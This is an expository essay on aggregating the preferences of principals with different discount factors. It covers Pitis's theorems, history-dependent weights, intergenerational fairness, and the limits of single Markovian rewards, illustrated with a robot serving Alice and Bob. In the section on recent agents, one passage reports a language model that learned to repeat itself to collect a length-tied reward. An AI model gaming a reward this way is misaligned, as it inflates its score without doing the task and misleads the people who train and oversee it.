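An agent never has to choose between plans that follow different histories. On Tuesday, a robot chooses only among plans that start on Tuesday, given what it did on Monday. If the aggregate ranks plans separately after each history, Harsanyi's theorem still implies that each ranking is a weighted sum, but the weights can differ between histories.

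Pitis gives up this assumption, which does less harm than giving up the others. Without the comparison between histories, the agent needs some extra memory, which an artificial agent can usually spare. Giving up Pareto indifference instead would allow a compromise discount factor, which conflicts with unanimity, and giving up time consistency would bring back the procrastination. Pitis also considers a rule called historical discounting, which sacrifices some consistency for fairness between generations, but that concern doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who are a fixed pair with one robot.

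### Weights that shrink at each principal's own rate

Once the weights can depend on history, the robot can use the rule that Millner and Heal found for groups, which multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. Pitis's possibility theorem establishes that an aggregate of this kind can satisfy the requirements, even if the discount factors vary with the state and action. If wᵢ(h) is principal i's weight after a history h that ends in state s, the weight after action a is

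wᵢ(next) = wᵢ(h) · γᵢ(s, a) / γ

The aggregate's discount factor is again γ, which we can set to 1 for now. The agent's reward for an action is Σwᵢ(h)Rᵢ(s, a), the sum of the principals' rewards, each multiplied by its current weight.

After one day of play, Bob's weight is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9. The robot now compares its plans for the second day.

| Plan from the second day | With fixed weights | With the new weights |
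|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Work forever | 3.00 | 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 |
| Play for one more day, then work forever | 3.20 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68 |

With the new weights, the robot starts work as planned. Starting work scores 0.02 higher than playing another day, the same margin by which one day of play beat two in the original table, because the robot is making the same comparison without the day that has already passed.

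One more day of play before work gives Bob 0.5 and takes 0.3 from Alice, because everything she receives comes a day later. The delay is worthwhile only while Bob's weight is more than 0.6 times Alice's. The ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's is 1 on the first day and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, on the second. It keeps falling whether the robot works or plays, so the robot never goes back to playing.

The starting weights determine how long Bob's turn lasts. If Bob's weight starts at four times Alice's, the ratio over the first five days is 4, then about 2.2, 1.2, 0.69 and 0.38, so the robot plays for four days before it starts work. Alice and Bob can bargain over these weights at the beginning, but they can't reset them every morning if they want the robot to keep to its plan.

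### One extra number for each principal

To compute a reward that depends on history, the agent only needs to track the current weights, not the whole history. This helps because histories grow longer over time and the number of possible histories grows much faster. Pitis therefore proposes state augmentation, in which the designer adds one number per principal to the state and the agent updates these numbers after every action. The combined reward is Markovian in this larger state, so standard reinforcement learning methods can use it without other changes.

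The theorem is consistent with the reward hypothesis as long as the state records Alice's and Bob's weights, because one scalar reward is then enough for both of them. A designer who leaves the weights out of the state can't compensate by changing the reward values.

Operations researchers, who study planning and management mathematically, had met the same difficulty earlier. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz explain that different discount factors arise when one problem combines several costs that fall over time at unrelated rates, such as the cost of making a new product and the price of computing power. They reduce a problem with several constant discount factors to a standard one by adding a step counter to the state. The counter is enough because the number of steps determines every weight. After t days, Bob's weight is 0.5ᵗ and Alice's is 0.9ᵗ.

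A counter is not enough if the discount factors vary with the action. Suppose the robot can also take Bob on a seven-day trip, which it treats as a single action. After the trip, Bob's weight is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, and Alice's is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. After one day of play, their weights would have been 0.5 and 0.9. Both histories contain one step, so the robot has to store the weights or count days instead of actions.

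The theorem does not determine the aggregate's discount factor. Multiplying both weights by the same number after some history does not change any decision made after that history. It could change how the agent looks ahead from an earlier step, but a different discount factor can cancel that effect. The table shows three equally good choices of discount factor for the robot, which plans to play on the first day and then work.

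| Aggregate's discount factor | Bob's weight on day 2 | Alice's weight on day 2 | Value of work forever on day 2 | Value of the plan on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.5 + 1 × 2.70 = 3.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.40 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 5.40 = 3.20 |

We therefore can't tell how patient the aggregate is from its discount factor alone, since a change in the weights can offset any change in the factor. A programmer may still have a reason to prefer one of the three factors. With a factor of 1, both weights shrink towards zero, and the computer eventually has trouble distinguishing them from zero. With 0.5, Alice's weight grows by 80% a day without limit. With 0.9, the larger of Alice's and Bob's discount factors, her weight stays at 1 and his falls. This factor is also below 1, as many standard methods for tasks without an end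 require.

### When a fixed sum is still enough

If Alice and Bob had the same discount factor, the right side of the equation in the proof would be zero and the robot could keep fixed weights. But the designer would need some evidence that the two are equally patient.

Applying one discount factor to everyone, on the grounds that it is correct and anyone who uses another is mistaken, gives an odd result in the example. A day of play adds 0.5 and a day of work adds 0.3, so with equal weights the robot plays forever, whatever the common factor is. By Alice's and Bob's own preferences, that is the worst plan in the original table. Giving Alice more than 5/3 times Bob's weight would make the robot work forever instead, and at exactly 5/3 every plan ties. Playing first and working later was an attractive compromise only because Bob cares about the near future and Alice about the distant one.

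The correction may still be right. If Bob discounts heavily because he forgets that he will be around next week, he may be grateful for it. But a designer who applies it overrules Bob's preferences, and needs an argument about the right discount factor that would also convince someone like Bob.

The result also does not apply if nobody discounts and every task ends, as in most training of language models. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, an answer has a finite length, so the total reward is finite even with a discount factor of 1, and nearly all training frameworks use that value. If several objectives each give a score when the answer is complete, the weighted sum of the scores is the same whether computed at the first word or near the last.

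Leaving out discounting is a choice here too. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a discount factor below 1, which makes a correct answer worth less the longer it takes to write. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, this shortened answers by 22% for a model with seven billion parameters and by 13% for one with eight billion, with no significant change in accuracy. The researchers chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, so the figures show what discounting can achieve after some tuning.

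In these experiments, the discount factor serves to shorten answers and does not represent anyone's attitude to the future. But when an assistant manages a year-long project for several people, those people have their own views about delay. Setting the training discount factor to 1 does not remove those views. If one person's reward for a finished project falls by 1% for each week of delay and another's falls by 10%, the rewards themselves include different discount factors, so the agent needs to know how much time has passed.

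Giving every principal the same discount rate does not remove every obstacle to a Markovian reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses how non-linear objectives, such as helping whoever is worst off, cause difficulties even when discount rates are fixed.

### Policies that choose at random

The theorem is easiest to state for policies that pick one definite action after each history. A language model instead assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at each step and draws one of them. Pitis extends both the impossibility and the possibility theorem to such randomised policies, but does not claim that the extension follows from principles of rationality.

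The expected-utility axioms concern lotteries in which chance selects a whole prospect at the start, so they do not directly cover a policy that draws a new action at every step. We can extend the Bellman formula to such a policy by valuing each random choice at the average value of its possible actions. Both expansions in the proof then become averages over actions, and comparing them leads to the same conflict between discount factors. The same remedy works if, after each draw, the agent updates the weights with the discount factors for the action it took.

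Rationality does not seem to require policies that choose at random. An agent that values a random choice at the average of its options' values never needs to make one, because that average cannot exceed the value of the best option. Language models sample for other reasons, such as to vary their answers and to try things out during training.

An agent with no memory can do better by randomising, as Bahmani and colleagues found in the hotel example. If an agent that can't count the years expands the hotel with a probability of 1/4 each year, Alice gets $10 million and Bob about $3.67 million, in present value. The total of $13.67 million is higher than the $13.50 million from never expanding, the best deterministic policy without a counter, but lower than the $14.11 million from waiting exactly two years. The randomising agent waits three years on average, but it sometimes expands at once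 and sometimes waits for ten years.

Randomizing does not help Alice and Bob's robot. If it plays each day with probability q, Bob's expected value is q and Alice's is 3(1 − q), so the total is 3 − 2q. The best policy without memory is q = 0, which means working forever, for a total of 3.00.

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proved that, with several discount factors, there are problems with finitely many states and actions in which every policy that depends only on the state, even a randomised one, falls short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount. An agent whose policy also depends on the time can avoid this loss, as Alice and Bob's robot does by playing only on the first day.

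### Recent agents with several discount factors

Computing a plan with changing weights is practical, at least when the agent already knows how its actions affect the world. Bahmani and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated problems. With two principals and up to 2,000 states, computing time grew in proportion to the number of states. They also ran it with as many as 101 principals. On problems with 30 states, planning took about 0.3 seconds when one principal's discount factor was 1.32 times the other's, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other's. Planning takes longer when the discount factors are similar because the agent has to look further ahead before the more patient principal's preferences determine every choice.

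Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, studied a single learning agent with hyperbolic discounting, which a mixture of many constant discount factors can produce. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues approximated such discounting by learning value functions for several discount factors, but its policy ignored the passage of time. Moghimi and colleagues corrected this by letting the policy depend on the time since the start. The corrected agent reached high returns faster in a simple environment and performed better on Atari video games, a common test for learning agents. One would expect this advantage from Pitis's theorem, since the older agent, like the robot, restarts its discounting at every step. The experiments also show that the error is large enough to matter in complex games, where ordinary learning errors could have hidden it.

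Some language-model training now also uses several discount factors. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that learned to repeat itself to collect a reward tied to the length of its reasoning. The researchers added a penalty for repetition and gave each type of reward its own discount factor. The paper reports that a low factor worked best for the penalty, because the penalty then fell on the repeated words themselves. The reward for a correct answer needed a high factor. When the researchers lowered it, the model quickly dropped any approach that did not seem to lead straight to an answer, and its results got worse.

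Their formula restarts every discount factor at each token, with the same weight on each reward, as the robot does each morning. This doesn't go against anyone's preferences, because the researchers chose the factors to show the model which tokens had caused which reward. If the factors had described what two users wanted, the same formula would have produced the inconsistency in Pitis's theorem.

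A task's formal definition may also include several discount factors that the training does not depend on. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train language models that can call tools such as search engines. The two objectives are to answer correctly and to make few tool calls. The task definition gives each objective its own discount factor, but the training method does not need discounting because it scores each attempt as a whole after it is finished.

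If it did apply different factors, even rewards that arrive together at the end could lead an agent to change its plan partway through. Suppose the factor is 0.99 per step for correctness and 0.95 for saving tool calls, and the weights start out equal. From the first step, correctness counts about 1.5 times as much as saving calls in an attempt that takes 10 steps, and about 7.9 times as much in one that takes 50. An agent that restarted its discounting at step 40 of the longer attempt would apply the ratio of 1.5 to the remaining 10 steps. It might then accept a less accurate answer to save a few calls, although it had originally planned to get the answer right. An agent that kept the weights in its state would still use 7.9. A language model can easily work out the weights within a single attempt, because its input contains everything it has written so far and it can count the steps. An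 assistant that starts each new conversation with an empty record would need to store the weights somewhere else.

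## Whose preferences should bind later generations

An agent that stores its principals' changing weights never has a reason to abandon its first plan. That suits Alice and Bob as long as nobody else is affected. But if the agent outlives them and passes to their grandchildren, it will still follow the weights Alice and Bob agreed on. Pitis remarks that this is almost what time consistency means, since the preferences held at the first step determine what happens at every later one.

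### Dictatorship by the first generation

Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, applied Arrow's conditions to an infinite sequence of generations, each of which ranks whole streams of events. They also required stationarity, which means that if two streams share a first period, dropping it must not change their ranking. As Bossert and Suzumura (2010) explain in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, any rule that meets these conditions makes the first generation a dictator, so society prefers whatever that generation strictly prefers.

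The dictator has to be the first generation because giving the decision to a later one could reverse the choice as time passes. Suppose the second generation in line always decided, and each generation cared only about its own period and preferred cake to bread. Plan X gives the first three generations bread, cake and bread, plan Y gives them bread, bread and cake, and the plans are the same after that. The second generation chooses X. Once the first period is over, the third generation is second in line, and it chooses Y.

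In this example, the first generation's preferences stop counting once its period ends. Ferejohn and Page instead kept consulting the first generation after its period had passed, and Packel proved in 1980 that no rule satisfies their version if generations can have any preferences. Bossert and Suzumura therefore drop the departed generation's preferences and assume that each generation cares only about its own period. If Pareto indifference also holds, one rule remains, which they call chronological dictatorship. The first generation decides, the second decides between options the first ranks equally, and so on. Under this rule, the first generation may use up a stock of oil that every generation depends on, even though it has no preferences about later periods.

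One could instead treat every generation as a principal and add up their utilities with positive weights. With infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Suppose each generation's weight is 0.9 times the previous one's, and utilities run from 0 to 1. The first 50 generations then hold 99.5% of the weight. If each of them prefers plan A to plan B by 0.01, the agent chooses A, even if every later generation gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1.

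Pitis calls this a finite-prefix dictatorship and considers it little better than rule by the first generation. That seems too harsh if the weights fall slowly, since the prefix may then cover thousands of generations. An agent that will serve exactly 100 generations can also give each 1% of the weight. Having to write down the later generations' utilities before those generations exist is the more practical difficulty.

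### Treating infinitely many generations equally

Giving up weighted sums does not remove the conflict. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) reviews attempts to combine strong Pareto with anonymity, which requires that a plan's rank stay the same when generations trade places. Suppose that under one plan only the first generation in every hundred has a good life, and under another only the last in every hundred has a bad one. The second plan is better for 98 generations in every hundred and worse for none, so strong Pareto ranks it higher. But both plans contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so rearranging the generations can turn the first plan into the second. Anonymity therefore ranks them equally.

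If only finitely many generations may trade places, the two conditions are compatible, but Lauwers and Zame proved that nobody can explicitly describe a rule that satisfies both and ranks every pair of plans. A designer can't program such a rule, so the agent's rule must leave some pairs of plans unranked or violate one of the conditions.

Stationarity causes trouble even in a simple case. Suppose anonymity also lets neighbouring generations trade places in pairs, all the way down the line.

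| Plan | Well-being of generations 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

B is A with the first two generations swapped, and C is A with every pair swapped, so all three plans tie. B and C both start with 0, so by stationarity they must still tie when their first generation is removed. The rest of C is identical to A, which ties with C. The rest of B is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is C with a better-off first generation, so strong Pareto ranks it above C and therefore above A, contradicting the tie that stationarity requires.

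Discounting avoids the contradiction by giving up anonymity. Lauwers illustrates the drawback with a forest. If every generation cuts moderately, each gets 0.25. Another plan is for *n* generations to save the trees and get 0.1 each, and for the next *n* to cut at full speed and get 1 each, which leaves every later generation with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and *n* = 79, the plan that destroys the forest scores about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for moderate cutting.

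*An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1995) requires that neither the present nor the future dictate. Its criteria add a term for long-run well-being to a weighted sum over generations. If each part counts for half, the moderate plan still scores 0.25, while destroying the forest scores 0.15 because its long-run well-being is 0. But these criteria violate stationarity, so a planner who reapplies one in every period may revise earlier plans.

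Alice and Bob's robot faces a small version of the same conflict. Suppose each day's decision-maker counts as a generation, and the robot picks the single daily routine that gives them the highest average value. The robot then works every day, which is worth 3.00 to each generation. If it instead played on the first day only, the first generation would get 3.20 and no other generation would lose, so this rule, which weights generations equally, violates strong Pareto.

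### Resetting the weights every N steps

Pitis proposes two compromises, both of which rely on the fact that a discounting generation cares little about the distant future. If the robot plays for a day and then works for 30 days, then whatever it does afterwards, the first generation already has about 3.09, more than it would get if the robot worked forever.

Under N-step commitment, the robot follows the first generation's plan for N steps, changing the weights as time consistency requires. The weights then return to their starting values, and the generation in charge plans the next N steps. In the work and play example, the robot plays on the first day of each N-step period and works on the others. The values below follow from the original rewards and discount factors.

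| Weights reset | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|
| Every day | 1.00 |
| Every 2 days | 2.09 |
| Every 10 days | 3.04 |
| Every 30 days | 3.19 |
| Never | 3.20 |

A monthly reset leaves the first generation almost as well off. Each generation between resets would prefer to play on its own day, which would be worth 0.2 more to it than working. It can't, but it still receives almost 3, compared with 1 if every generation had its way. These generations can reasonably complain about the timing, because a generation has full control if it arrives on a reset day and none if it arrives a day later.

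### Blending old weights with new ones

Historical discounting removes these sudden changes. At every step, the robot mixes the inherited weights with those that the current generation would choose. If yᵢ is principal i's weight and wᵢ is the weight a new generation would give that principal, the update is

yᵢ(next) = η · yᵢ(now) · γᵢ/γ + (1 − η) · wᵢ(new)

The first term is the time-consistent update multiplied by η (eta), a number between 0 and 1. The agent keeps to the original plan if η is 1, and each generation starts afresh if η is 0.

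Suppose η is 0.99, the aggregate's discount factor γ is 0.9, and every generation would give Alice and Bob a weight of 1 each. Alice's weight stays at 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. Bob's falls to 0.99 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.01 = 0.56 on the second day and about 0.32 on the third, and settles near 0.02. The robot plays only when Bob's weight is more than 0.6 times Alice's, so it plays on the first day and works every day after that.

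The aggregate's discount factor made no difference to a fully consistent agent, but it matters here. If the factor were 0.5, Alice's inherited weight would grow by 78% a day, and the new generation's contribution of 0.01 would soon be negligible. Later generations would lose their say because of a setting that looks technical. Pitis leaves the choice of factor open and warns that it is a normative question.

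The rule has more effect when preferences change. In Pitis's numerical example, Bob gradually shifts over the first ten steps from preferring play today to preferring occasional play. After that, play is worth 0.5 only if there has been none in the previous nine steps, and its discount factor is 0.9, the same as for work. Pitis reports the robot's behaviour and the value of that behaviour to the first generation. The last column applies the same rewards to the generation on day 11, when the change is complete.

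| η | What the robot does | Value to the first generation | Value to the day-11 generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 | 3.00 |

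Moving from 1 to 0.9 reduces the first generation's value by 3% and increases the day-11 generation's by 6%. At 0.98 the robot eventually adopts the new routine, but too late to help the people on day 11 much.

Both compromises depart from time consistency. N-step commitment breaks old plans on dates known in advance, while historical discounting weakens them a little at every step. A value of η means little without a step length. At η = 0.98, the inherited share halves about every 34 steps, which is about a month if a step is a day and roughly a thousand years if it is a human generation.

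Somebody also has to choose η, and Pitis offers no rule for choosing it. The first generation would choose 1, and any later generation that could change the setting would be tempted to choose 0 for its predecessors' plans and 1 for its own. Judging by the figures, the founders have little reason to insist on 1, but only because they discount the future heavily. Founders who cared almost as much about the distant future as about today would lose far more by accepting a lower value.

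Millner and Heal describe a nation that finds enough oil to last for generations. A purely normative planner would add up the lifetime utilities of everyone ever born and ignore what the living think they owe their descendants. Such a planner is time-consistent, but the living would have to set their own views aside. Millner and Heal expect them to bargain over those views instead, and expect each later generation to do the same. Founders who set η for an agent are therefore relying on their successors not to replace it.

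### Counting future people in the unanimity condition

In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) bind the planner to a preference only when everyone in the present generation and every future one shares it. This condition, intergenerational Pareto, is weaker than the usual one because more people can object. It allows the planner to use one constant discount factor and still give everyone a positive weight.

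In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about what happens from then on, and leaves a successor with the same tastes and discount factor. Suppose Constantine and Patience have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and the planner gives each a weight of 0.5. If the planner's discount factor is 0.9, each family's utility in the second period must count for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Constantine's own concern for that period supplies 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so his successor's weight is 0.20. Patience's concern supplies 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so her successor's weight is 0.05. If the planner's discount factor were 0.7, each family's utility should count for only 0.35, and Patience's successor would need a weight of −0.05.

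Feng and Ke prove that if people's tastes differ enough (none of their utility functions is a weighted sum of the others), the planner must be more patient than the most patient person. If everyone has the same tastes and the horizon is finite, only the combined total matters, and the planner's discount factor need only exceed that of the least patient person. The couple's compromise of 0.65 is then acceptable. A planner using it still rejects the three-period change that both of them like, but their successors would also object to that change, because it takes units away in the second period, when they arrive.

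The planner can repeat this calculation in every period, starting with the generation then alive, and still keep to the old plan. Its reward can also be Markovian, because the discount factor and the weights on different tastes never change. But a planner more patient than everyone alive can make them wait when they would all prefer the earlier reward. The guarantee to later generations also depends on their inheriting their ancestors' tastes, which they don't in Pitis's example.

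Feng and Ke think their result supports a social discount rate near zero, like the one in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. It does so only if some people are extremely patient, though even one such person can set the minimum patience for the whole society.

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, studies planners who admit that their views on the future may change. An earlier version, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, gives an example with two types of planner. Each type values the next year partly by its own standards and partly by the other's. If their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 and they give both standards equal weight, both apply a discount factor of about 0.65 a year to the distant future. Valuing year 100 mixes the two standards 100 times, which removes the difference between the types' long-run discount factors. If each gives the other's standards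 a weight of 10%, the common factor is about 0.73, and it approaches 0.8, the more patient planner's own factor, as that weight approaches zero.

Planners who allow for changes in their views may still disagree about the near future, but the effect on policy can be large. In *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, Jaakkola and Millner (2020) find that if planners allow for one change of view every 40 years, the range of their estimates of the social cost of carbon shrinks by a factor of 4.6. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) treat some ethical disagreements about discounting as permanent and propose ways to combine the competing theories.

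This open-mindedness makes the planner time-inconsistent. Today the planner ranks next year's options by a mixture of both standards. If the same type is still in charge next year, it will judge that year's consumption by its own standards alone, and may overturn the plan it made when trying to be fair to its successors.

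## Fairness rules that no weighted sum can express

A weighted sum may be unable to express what Alice and Bob want even if they hold the same beliefs and are equally patient. Suppose their robot has three options, which are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with Alice's utility first. They want it to follow a max-min rule, which ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off and which some researchers also use to train language models. The options score 0, 0 and 4 under this rule, so the robot should choose (4, 4). No weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first, because if the weights add up to 1, it scores 4, while giving everything to whoever has the larger weight scores at least 5.

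If the robot can randomise, a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each principal an expected 5, and both prefer that to (4, 4). With equal weights, the toss scores the same as giving everything to Alice or to Bob, and with any other weights, one of those extremes scores higher.

The max-min rule favours the toss when we apply it to expected utilities, but it favours (4, 4) when we apply it to final outcomes, because the toss always leaves somebody with 0. Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that, by Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants the group to prefer equality must give up either expected utility for the group or the Pareto principle.

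| Rule | Score of (4, 4) | Score of the coin toss | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected utility | 4 | 5 | Expected utility for the group |
| Expected value of the smallest utility | 4 | 0 | Ex ante Pareto |
| Sum with equal weights | 8 | 10 | Preference for equality |

The same choice arises with milder rules. Pitis discusses a family that applies a nonlinear function, such as a square root, to each principal's utility before adding. With square roots of expected utilities, each extreme scores about 3.2 and the coin toss about 4.5. An expected-utility maximiser would have to value the toss at 3.2, the average score of its two outcomes.

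### Which objectives a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* works out when a reinforcement learning agent can follow a fairness rule by maximising one Markovian reward. Each principal has a Markovian reward, and all of them share a discount factor between 0 and 1. An objective is any rule that ranks all policies, including randomised ones, using only each policy's value to each principal. A single reward expresses the objective if it ranks every pair of policies the same way, in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

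If some Markovian reward expresses an objective, then provably so does a fixed weighted sum of the principals' rewards. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights need not be positive.

The proof describes each policy by how many times it is expected to visit each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. A policy's value under any reward is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward, so the value is linear in the counts. If two policies are equally good for every principal, the objective must rank them equally, and so must the single reward. If a policy sometimes tries every action, its visit counts can shift slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Any shift that leaves all the principals' values unchanged must also leave the single reward's value unchanged. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the single reward's value must then be a weighted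 sum of the principals' values plus a constant.

Harsanyi's theorem does not directly cover this case because it concerns every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while an agent can face infinitely many possible histories and can bring about only some lotteries over them.

Matching the whole ranking is a demanding requirement. A reward of 1 for choosing (4, 4) and 0 for anything else would make the robot choose (4, 4) every time, but it would also rank the fair coin toss level with giving everything to Alice. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because agents seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. They apply the theorem to four objectives.

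| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | By the value to the worst-off principal | The same principal is worst off under every policy |
| Lexicographic | By Alice's value, with Bob's used only to break ties | Bob is always indifferent, or his preferences match or exactly reverse Alice's |
| Threshold count | By how many principals reach a set value | No principal reaches it under some policies and misses it under others |
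| Constraint | By Alice's value, once Bob's reaches a set level | Bob's value never rises above the level or never falls below it, or both have the same preferences |

The entry for max-min needs one more exception. If Alice and Bob rank all policies the same way, then ranking policies by their value to the worse-off principal gives that same ranking, even if Alice is worse off under some policies and Bob under others.

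No single reward can always reproduce the ranking given by max-min, which judges a policy by its value to the worse-off person. Suppose a robot gives a cake worth 10 to either Alice or Bob each day, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing Alice is worth (100, 0), always choosing Bob is worth (0, 100), and tossing a coin every day is worth (50, 50). Max-min ranks the first two policies equally, so a single reward would have to be the same whoever gets the cake. The coin toss would then have the same total reward as the other two policies, but max-min ranks it higher.

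Giving Alice a very large weight can imitate a lexicographic rule that puts her first, but no finite weight matches the rule on every lottery. With weights of 100 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the three original options score 1,000, 10 and 404, which matches the rule's order. Now consider a lottery in which the robot gives Alice the 10 with a probability of 39.9% and gives it to Bob otherwise. Its expected value is (3.99, 6.01), so the lexicographic rule ranks it below (4, 4), but the weighted sum ranks it above, by about 405 to 404. Raising Alice's weight to 1,000 corrects this ranking, but the same error returns when her probability is 39.99%.

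An agent can still follow these rules if its designer does not require a single reward. If a smooth formula combines the principals' values, the agent can estimate each value separately and adjust its policy to raise the combined score. Skalse and Abate suggest a softened version of max-min as the formula. The theorem is more of a problem for methods that learn a single reward from people's judgements, because no such reward fits the judgements of someone who applies max-min.

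### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients whose need, expected benefit and waiting time are equal. Giving the kidney to one patient is no better than giving it to the other, but many people think a fair lottery is better than simply choosing one.

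The independence axiom rules out this preference. Consider two gambles that both give Alice the kidney if a coin lands heads. On tails, the first gives it to Bob and the second gives it to Alice. The group is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, so independence requires it to be indifferent between the gambles. But the first gamble is the fair lottery, and the second gives Alice the kidney for certain. Diamond therefore rejected independence for the group's preferences but kept the Pareto principle. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that even very weak requirements to give people fair chances are inconsistent with the axiom.

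Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite a court case from an 1841 shipwreck. A seaman named Holmes had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. One of his reasons was that a lottery guards against partiality. That reason is compatible with independence, because a choice free of corruption is a better outcome. Diamond's objection needs the stronger claim that the chance itself matters, even when an honest official would otherwise decide.

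Harsanyi (1978) argued in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* that policy decisions must satisfy the axioms of rational choice. He thought that anyone who wants more equality than a weighted sum provides should give up the Pareto condition rather than these axioms, though he warned that this would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

He also denied that lotteries make decisions fairer, and added that life is random enough without them. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If doctors could reshuffle everyone's genes at random, everyone would have an equal chance of the best genes, but few people would call that an improvement.

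### After the coin has landed

Epstein and Segal answer that the genetic lottery has already taken place, so a second lottery would add nothing. They answer a related puzzle the same way. Suppose the robot tosses a coin for the cake and Alice wins. If tossing was better than simply giving Alice the cake before the toss, it still seems better afterwards, so the robot keeps tossing and never hands over the cake. The robot avoids this if it takes into account that Bob has already had his chance.

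If a group ignores that chance, it can also spoil the rest of its plan. In an example adapted from Epstein and Segal, Alice and Bob both need a medical treatment that only one of them can have, and they have two units of money to share. The treatment is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money. This plan is worth 5 + 2 = 7 to each of them, so the product is 49.

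Suppose Alice wins the toss. If the group considers only what is still possible and multiplies Alice's utility by Bob's, sharing the money scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving it all to Bob scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the group breaks the plan. A group that remembers the toss first averages each person's utility with what they would have had if Bob had won, which is 2 for Alice and 12 for Bob. Sharing the money then scores 7 × 7 = 49 and giving it all to Bob scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so the group keeps to the plan. Pitis interprets independence as the requirement to ignore alternatives that didn't happen. A consistent group that cares about fair chances must violate that requirement, and its reward must depend on history.

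Harsanyi's objection still has some force, because somebody has to decide which past draws count. Suppose the army must draft one of two men who differ only in eye colour, and its rule is to draft the one with green eyes. Their eye colour was a matter of chance, so before birth each man was equally likely to be drafted. Whether the army should now hold a lottery depends on whether it considers their claims equal today, and Epstein and Segal's model leaves that open.

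Their replacement for independence has two parts. If the group is indifferent between two options, it must not matter which of them gets the larger probability in a lottery between them. If the principals also disagree about which option is better, an even lottery must be strictly better than either. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two principals with positive utilities a and b, one example is

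λ(a² + b²) + 2ab

where λ is at least 0 and below 1. In the opening example, each extreme scores 100λ, (4, 4) scores 32 + 32λ, and the fair coin toss scores 50 + 50λ. The toss always wins. The even option beats the extremes only if λ is below about 0.47, so λ controls how much efficiency the group will give up for equality. At λ = 1 the formula becomes (a + b)², which ranks options exactly as an equally weighted sum does. For lower values, adding a constant to one person's utilities can change the ranking, so a designer has to fix the zero of each scale as well as its unit.

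John Broome's response to Diamond keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting a kidney through a fair lottery then counts as a different outcome from getting one because an official chose you, so the two gambles no longer have equally good results. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree but point out that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. For an agent, the fuller description also means that the state must include a record of how the agent made the choice.

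Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which a chance of receiving a good has value of its own. Suppose a kidney is worth 10 to each of two patients and a half chance of one is worth 6. A lottery between them is then worth 12 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one of them is worth 10. Adding up benefits now favours the lottery, but this violates Harsanyi's assumption that each patient maximises expected utility.

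### Remembering who has been served

Skalse and Abate suggest that a max-min agent may need to know how much each principal has already received. It does need to know this if it can't choose its actions at random, because it then has to favor the principals in turn. If only expected totals matter, it can toss a coin every day without keeping track of what each principal has received.

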